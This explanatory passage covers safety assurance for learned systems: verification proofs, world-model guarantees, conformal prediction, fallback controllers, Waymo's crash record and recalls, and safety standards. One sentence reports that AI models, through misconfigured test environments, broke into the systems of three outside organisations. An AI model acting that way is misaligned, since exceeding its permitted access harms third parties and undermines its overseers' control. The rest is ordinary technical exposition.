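Researchers usually prove local robustness instead. They take a photograph that a person has labelled and prove that the model gives the same answer for every slightly altered version of it. The proof doesn't cover a pedestrian who looks different from everyone in the photographs, and it doesn't show that the answer is right.

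The competition's sentence classifiers show the same gap. One must recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The benchmark's designers reworded each question in many ways, used a language model to convert every version into 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing the results. A certificate proves that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in this box. A new wording can still fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

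Another approach uses a generator to describe the images. In one benchmark, a network turns a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings into a picture of a vehicle at that distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The property to prove is simply that the estimate is close to the input distance. Of 21 such problems, the winner proved the property in 9 and found counterexamples in the other 12. The proofs cover every picture that the generator can produce from the stated inputs, but real cameras may produce pictures that the generator cannot.

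ACAS Xu largely avoids the problem with pixels because its inputs are physical quantities. Yet 35 of its networks violated the second property in the table. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so they may not rate "clear of conflict" highly even when the intruder is far away. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable, so the mistake was in the property. The proofs also cover only the advice. Whether aircraft that follow it avoid each other depends on how they move and on whether the sensors measure the distance correctly.

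### Guarantees relative to a world model

To prove something about collisions or power cuts, engineers have to include the physical world in the mathematics. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a general scheme for this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), with three parts: a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. The proof may also put an upper limit on the probability of harm.

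A simple version for an electricity grid shows how this works. Let x be the deviation of the grid's frequency from its target, in hertz. According to the world model, the controller halves the deviation every second, and disturbances add at most 0.1 in either direction. The specification requires that x always stays between −0.2 and 0.2. If it is in this range now, then a second later its size is at most

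0.5 · 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2,

so it remains in the range forever. Checking this takes one line, although finding a suitable range for a real grid is much harder. Ammann wants AI systems to do the searching, while a small, trusted program checks what they find. Nobody then has to trust the AI system that found the proof.

The proof applies only while the disturbance stays within the limit of 0.1. If a power station fails and causes a disturbance of 0.3, the deviation can reach 0.4 even though the proof contains no error. The 2025 competition included a more realistic case, a controller that keeps a drone stable. The winner solved all 80 problems, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. But these problems represented the drone's physics with a small neural network trained to approximate the equations of motion. The proofs therefore apply to the approximation, and extending them to a real drone requires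 showing that it behaves closely enough like the approximation.

Andrew Dickson's central objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules, and that even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* similarly argues that proving an action harmless to people would require knowledge of biology far beyond current science. The speaker supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other safety work.

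A guarantee does not always need complete rules. The grid proof requires a limit on the size of disturbances, not a theory of their causes, and engineers can choose a cautious limit. Dickson's objection is therefore weaker for grids or aircraft, where engineers have long used and tested such models. It is very strong for a system that may act anywhere, because no one knows how to write a world model that covers everything a general-purpose assistant could cause, or a cautious limit that would still let it do anything useful.

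Supporters have also proposed replacing the network once it has learned its task. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes an automated method that extracts the algorithm from a network trained to add numbers, rewrites it as an ordinary program, and proves that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those not in the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example. It works because addition, unlike recognising a pedestrian, has an exact definition and a short program.

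The best-known attempt to put the 2024 proposal into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme, initially led by Dalrymple, began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful systems should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so the programme would develop tools for them instead of training its own specialised models.

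In the May 2026 plan, Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to the tools and will apply them first to cybersecurity. Ammann also acknowledges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The plan presents aims and open questions, but no finished system with a guarantee about its effects in the physical world. The seL4 example comes from earlier work on conventional software, so it supports the new focus on cybersecurity better than the original ambition.

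If the tools succeed, proofs will become much easier to produce, but people will still have to judge the assumptions behind them. Ammann expects that people will mainly have to trust the specifications and world models, and the programme funds work to help them find hidden assumptions and missing cases. It also plans monitors that compare new observations with the world model while the system runs. For the grid, a monitor could report a disturbance above 0.1 as soon as it occurs. The proof would no longer apply, but a backup controller might still have time to act.

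## Restricting, monitoring and revising a deployed system

A backup controller that takes over from a model reduces the harm from the model's mistakes without improving the model itself. Driverless taxis depend on several measures of this kind. Waymo runs the leading service in the United States. By November 2026 its cars had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but California had banned them from freeways because they kept entering roadworks.

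### Restricting where the cars drive

The simplest measure is to keep a system out of conditions it handles badly. The driver-assistance system discussed earlier errs on 1% of images on dry roads and 10% in rain. In a region where it rains 40% of the time, turning the system off in rain cuts its error rate from 4.6% to 1% but makes it unavailable 40% of the time.

Waymo sets few limits on the conditions in which its driverless cars may operate. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, describes an operational design domain that includes every type of road, every speed limit, all hours of the day, and all rain and fog within a mapped area. The cars may not operate when snow or ice is widespread on the road. Waymo can tighten the limits at any time, for example during a storm.

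Some limits of a domain are easier to detect than others. Satellite positioning and a map show whether a car is inside the approved area. Recognising ice or dense fog takes sensors and often a learned model, and the National Academies warn that such a detector will also make errors. Suppose a taxi service does not operate in dense fog, which occurs in 10 of every 1,000 hours. Its detector recognises 95% of the foggy hours and raises a false alarm in 2% of the others. In every 1,000 hours, the cars would drive through half an hour of fog and stop unnecessarily for about 20 hours.

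The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Proposed Regulatory Text* (2025) would require manufacturers to certify that their cars cannot drive themselves outside their stated operating domain. But a change in the weather can take a car outside that domain mid-trip, with nobody at the wheel, so Waymo designs its cars to reach a "minimal risk condition", which can mean pulling over at a safe place.

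A domain can also include hazards that its description does not mention. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. The software could make a car slow down in such places and then drive into the water. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled 3,791 cars and tightened its weather limits while it worked on a software fix. But weather is only a rough guide to flooding. A limit on heavy rain keeps cars off many passable roads, and a road can stay flooded after the rain stops.

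Boundaries around software can also fail. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that misconfigured test environments had let its models break into the systems of three outside organisations.

### Answering only the easier cases

Inside its domain, a system can still reject predictions that are probably wrong. Researchers call this selective prediction. For example, engineers might rank 1,000 objects by the model's confidence and accept its predictions only for those at the top. The third column of the table shows how the error rate changes with the share of objects for which they accept a prediction.

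| Share of objects answered | Wrong answers | Error rate | Error rate with 10 confidently misread objects added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| 70% | 3 | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| 85% | 9 | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| 95% | 24 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| 100% | 50 | 5.0% | 5.9% |

Leaving out the least certain 5% of the objects halves the error rate, because more than half of the errors are among them. The last column adds ten novel objects that the model gets wrong with high confidence. The error rate in that column falls to 1.8%, then rises as the model answers fewer objects, because the ten errors stay near the top of the confidence ranking. If the model answered only 100 of the original objects and these ten, its error rate would be at least 9%. Selective prediction therefore works only as well as the ranking, which novel inputs often make less reliable.

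Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv showed in 2017 how to choose the cut-off so that the error rate on answered cases stays below a chosen level with high confidence. On ImageNet, they guaranteed an error rate of 2% with 99.9% confidence while answering almost 60% of the images, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the model's top five. The guarantee holds only if later images come from the same distribution as those used to choose the cut-off.

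### Conformal prediction

A model can return a list of possible labels instead of declining to answer. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, makes the list just long enough to contain the right label with a chosen probability, such as 80%. It works with any model.

1. Engineers take ten labelled objects that they did not use for training. Each object's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right label. Suppose the scores, in order, are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.90.
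2. They multiply 10 + 1 by 0.8, which gives 8.8, and round up to 9. The ninth-smallest score, 0.60, becomes the threshold.
3. For each new object, they list every label whose score would be at most 0.60. These are the labels to which the model gives a probability of at least 40%.

If the model gives an object a 93% chance of being a pedestrian, the list contains only "pedestrian". If it gives 55% to "pedestrian", 42% to "cyclist" and 3% to "other", the list contains the first two, and the car has to drive safely for both. If no label reaches 40%, the list is empty, which suggests that the object is unusual.

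The guarantee follows from symmetry. If the new object comes from the same distribution as the ten others, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the eleven. The list omits the right label only if the new score ranks tenth or eleventh, which happens 2 times out of 11. It therefore contains the right label 9 times out of 11, or 82% of the time. This share is called the coverage.

With only ten labelled objects, conformal prediction can guarantee 95% coverage only by listing every label, because 11 · 0.95 rounds up to 11 and there is no eleventh score. To omit the right label only once in a million cases without always listing every label, engineers need at least 999,999 labelled objects. Conformal prediction therefore needs a similar amount of data to testing.

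The 82% is also an average over all objects. If nine in ten objects appear by day, coverage could be 88% by day and only 26% at night. Users would prefer a guarantee for each input, but Vovk, and later Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues, proved that this is impossible in any useful form. If exact inputs never repeat, a method that guarantees 80% coverage for each input under every distribution must include each label at least 80% of the time for almost every input, which it could do without using the image.

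Almost any image could lie in a tiny region where a different label is right, like the narrow interval of exceptions between 0 and 1. A finite sample would almost certainly miss such a region, so the method has to allow for both labels.

The theorem does not rule out a guarantee for a short list of groups. Engineers can calibrate separately for day and night and get at least 80% coverage in each, if they have enough examples of both. They have to think of the groups in advance, so the guarantee does not extend to a group nobody has identified.

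Coverage can also fall when conditions change. If half of all objects appear at night in winter, the average coverage in the example drops from 82% to 57%. Engineers who know the new share of night-time objects can correct for it by reweighting the scores. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method in 2021 that does not need this knowledge. It adjusts the allowed miss rate α after each prediction:

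next α = current α + γ · (target − miss).

Here "miss" is 1 if the list omitted the right label and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. After a miss, α falls and the lists become longer. With a target miss rate of 20% and γ = 0.05, the actual rate over 1,000 predictions is within 1.7 percentage points of the target for any sequence of inputs, even one that keeps shifting. But the method needs the right label after each prediction, and most of the misses may still occur in the most dangerous situations.

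A moving car cannot decline to act, so when its model abstains, the car has to drive more cautiously. The National Academies describe a vision system that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should slow down and move closer, because the object may then become recognisable. This gives the system time to take a better measurement, which can lower the Bayes error as well as the risk.

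### Switching to a simple controller

Engineers can also let an unverified controller run a system as long as a verified one could still take over in time to prevent an accident. Lui Sha and colleagues developed this arrangement, called Simplex, in the 1990s. It consists of a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers can prove safe, and a rule for switching between them.

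Suppose a learned planner drives a car at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), and the simple controller only brakes in a straight line. If the brakes slow the car by 6 metres per second every second, it needs 20²/(2 · 6) ≈ 33 metres to stop. The rule checks the road ten times a second, so the car travels 2 metres between checks. If the simple controller takes over at the first check that finds a stationary obstacle within 36 metres, the car has at least 34 metres left to brake. It stops in time whatever the planner was about to do, so nobody has to verify the planner for this purpose.

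The weak point is the switching condition. On a wet road, the brakes might slow the car by only 4 metres per second every second, so the car would need 50 metres to stop and would hit the obstacle at about 38 kilometres an hour. If the sensors miss the obstacle, the system never switches to the simple controller. Engineers can assume weak brakes and poor sensors at all times, but the simple controller will then interrupt the planner more often. The proof doesn't require a reliable planner, but it does require reliable measurements for the switch, and those may themselves come from a learned model.

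The F-16 fighter has used a related system since 2014, with a human pilot in the role of the complex controller. Its computer continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow in an automatic pull-up and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. The system has to take over late, because pilots would turn it off if it often interrupted low flying. It also depends on an accurate map and an accurate estimate of the aircraft's position.

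Darren Cofer and colleagues at Collins Aerospace applied this kind of design to a learned component in 2020. In their demonstration, a neural network guided a taxiing aircraft while several independent monitors checked for danger. The system stayed safe even when the network was defective. Taxiing suits the method because a slow aircraft can simply stop.

A driverless taxi can cause harm by stopping. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Waymo cars repeatedly blocked emergency vehicles in San Francisco, and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that cars shut down during a power cut in the city. If the same event stops many cars at once, stops that would be safe individually can obstruct a whole district. California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers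 to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* describes new state rules that require operators to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and let officials electronically order cars out of an emergency zone.

### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares its crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table shows approximate counts, calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

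| Type of crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,020 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 440 | 80 | 82% |

The comparison uses the method from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles by Waymo's own researchers. The human figures come from police reports for passenger vehicles in the same counties, weighted toward the areas where Waymo drives most. People don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so the researchers raise the human injury figure accordingly. Without this correction the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the correction explains only a small part of the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

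With only three serious crashes, chance matters more. The usual 95% confidence range for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to a reduction of 85% to 99%. The mileage is close to the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a self-driving car. But Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and it changed its software repeatedly over those miles.

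Waymo acknowledges that the comparison does not adjust for the time of day, that the human average includes drunk and tired drivers, and that the benchmarks exclude freeways and contain almost no driving in snow.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) supports the main result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes, over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers had to judge which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, and counted only 22% of the 736 relevant crashes that self-driving companies had reported.

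The results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS also considers the federal reporting system too weak to monitor a large expansion. Companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate crash rates for its competitors.

The number of miles matters because a growing fleet can have more crashes even as it becomes safer. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year, although its own analysis found a falling crash rate per mile. Together, the two comparisons are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the surface streets where the cars operate, but they provide no evidence about freeways.

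### Repeated failures at roadworks

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Its co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said at the time that "the edge cases are different" on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) and later press reports describe what followed.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks six times. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes. |
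| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes. |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again. |
| 16 to 29 June | New software reaches all the affected cars. Freeway service begins to resume on 25 June. |
| 5 November | Three cars enter closed lanes on Route 101 near Burlingame. |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police vehicles that are holding back traffic on another freeway. |
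| 11 November | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. |
| 19 November | Waymo files another recall for closed freeway lanes, without a finished remedy. |

The November dates come from two Straits Times articles, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* and *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. California's regulator called the cars an "imminent hazard" because workers and equipment were present in the construction zones. Waymo replied that the November incidents at roadworks caused no injuries or collisions.

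A crash rate counts only the cases that end in a crash, so Dietterich recommends that operators also count anomalies and near misses, which can reveal a new kind of failure before it hurts anyone. Some near misses are hard to notice. Suppose a car must stay 2 metres away from pedestrians, and it does so only because a pedestrian jumps out of the way. The car's records show no violation. To detect the problem, software would have to calculate what would have happened if the pedestrian had not moved.

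After detecting a near miss, engineers have to find the cause, collect suitable data, change the system and test it again. Dietterich stresses that diagnosis requires a model of how the system's parts affect one another. According to the recall report on the roadworks, for example, the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. More pictures of traffic cones could help with the recognition failures but would not correct a wrong priority.

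Waymo's June update addressed both causes and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. The company also improved its information about planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one. Three cars still drove into a closed zone in November. Waymo attributes the latest recall to unusual circumstances. The update may therefore have worked for the situations that prompted it without covering every kind of closure.

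An earlier repair had a similar problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo updated the software, but in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, since most of the known violations had happened after it. Neither case shows an irreducible limit, because the information a driver needs is visible on the road. Both show that testing the repair, the last step, matters as much as the other steps.

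A shared design also makes errors less independent. Seven cars entered closed lanes on the same day, presumably because they all ran the same faulty software, whereas one human driver's mistake does not spread to others in this way. But new software reached 3,871 cars within two weeks, and no one can retrain thousands of human drivers that fast.

### Staying ready to adapt

The National Academies consider this outer loop of detection and revision necessary for any system in an open world, where new situations occur even inside the operational design domain. Woods argues that surprises never end, so a resilient system must be "poised to adapt". Dietterich explains that designers who optimise for cost or weight end up close to the safe limits for known hazards, which leaves little margin for an unknown one.

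Dietterich proposes keeping the design process on standby after release. This means keeping the engineers, simulators and test data available so that work can resume as soon as something unexpected happens. Someone also needs the authority to suspend the service in the meantime, as Waymo did the day after the seven cars entered the closed lanes. These preparations can reduce how often a new kind of failure recurs, though they cannot prevent the first one.

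Dietterich suggests that AI systems might safely do part of this work, such as adding a newly found hazard to a car's route planner or preparing data for retraining. Larger changes should involve people, because safety also depends on the organisations around the car. He describes the company, its regulators and elected officials as parts of one control system. Budget cuts can disturb this system as much as a new kind of vehicle can.

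Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, draws a more critical conclusion from the police incident of 6 November. In a traffic break, patrol cars weave slowly across all lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. Hogan had never heard of traffic breaks before moving to California, but used common sense and stayed behind the patrol cars. The comparison suggests that a driver with broad knowledge needs fewer revisions, but still needs some, since human drivers also misread unfamiliar situations.

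### Standards and safety cases

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, sets out a procedure for finding situations that developers did not anticipate. It covers hazards that arise even though nothing is broken, for example because a sensor or a learned model is not good enough for the situation. The standard classifies situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them.

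| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | the car handles the situation safely, and tests confirm it | developers know that the car may fail |
| Unknown | nobody has considered the situation, but the car would handle it safely | nobody has considered the situation, and the car may fail |

Another recall in November shows how a situation can move between the table's categories. A Waymo car followed a police officer's hand signals at an intersection. Something then briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. If nobody had considered this case before, the collision turned an unknown hazard into a known one. Waymo completed a software update on 6 November, and if tests confirm that it works, the situation becomes a known one that the car handles safely. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that 4,488 cars were recalled.

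Developers who follow the standard look for unknown hazards through analysis, simulation and long test drives before release, and keep looking once the cars are in use. Because they can never show that no unknown hazards remain, the standard requires an argument that the remaining risk is acceptably low. To make that argument, developers again face the difficulty of estimating the probability of situations that are missing from the data.

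ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this approach to the learned components of road vehicles. Developers must derive the model's safety requirements from the vehicle's, show that the training and test data meet stated requirements, analyse how the model can fail, and monitor it in use. They combine the evidence to argue that the model is safe enough for its role.

That argument becomes part of the safety case for the whole vehicle. According to the National Academies, the American standard UL 4600 requires evidence and reasoning for every safety claim, including claims about design decisions and tests. California now requires a structured safety case before it issues a permit. Waymo uses its safety framework and safety case to decide whether new software is safe enough. It uses the crash comparisons only to check the result afterwards, because software that has not yet been on the road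 has no crash record to compare.

Aviation authorities are more cautious about revision. The usual rules for aircraft software require developers to trace each part of the code to a requirement. This works badly for a learned model, because nobody wrote its parameters to meet a requirement. In its 2024 guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency instead asks applicants to define the operational design domain, show that the data cover it, and verify the trained model. The guidance covers models that stop learning before they enter service. The US Federal Aviation Administration also distinguishes these fixed models from those that keep learning in use in its 2024 roadmap, and recommends introducing AI in small steps.

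The US Food and Drug Administration allows manufacturers to include a change control plan in their application for a medical device. The plan describes the intended changes to the model, the method for retraining and testing it, and the risks and benefits of each change. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This speeds up routine retraining, for example on images from a new scanner. Repairing an unforeseen failure may require a change outside the plan, and the manufacturer may then have to apply again before releasing the repair.
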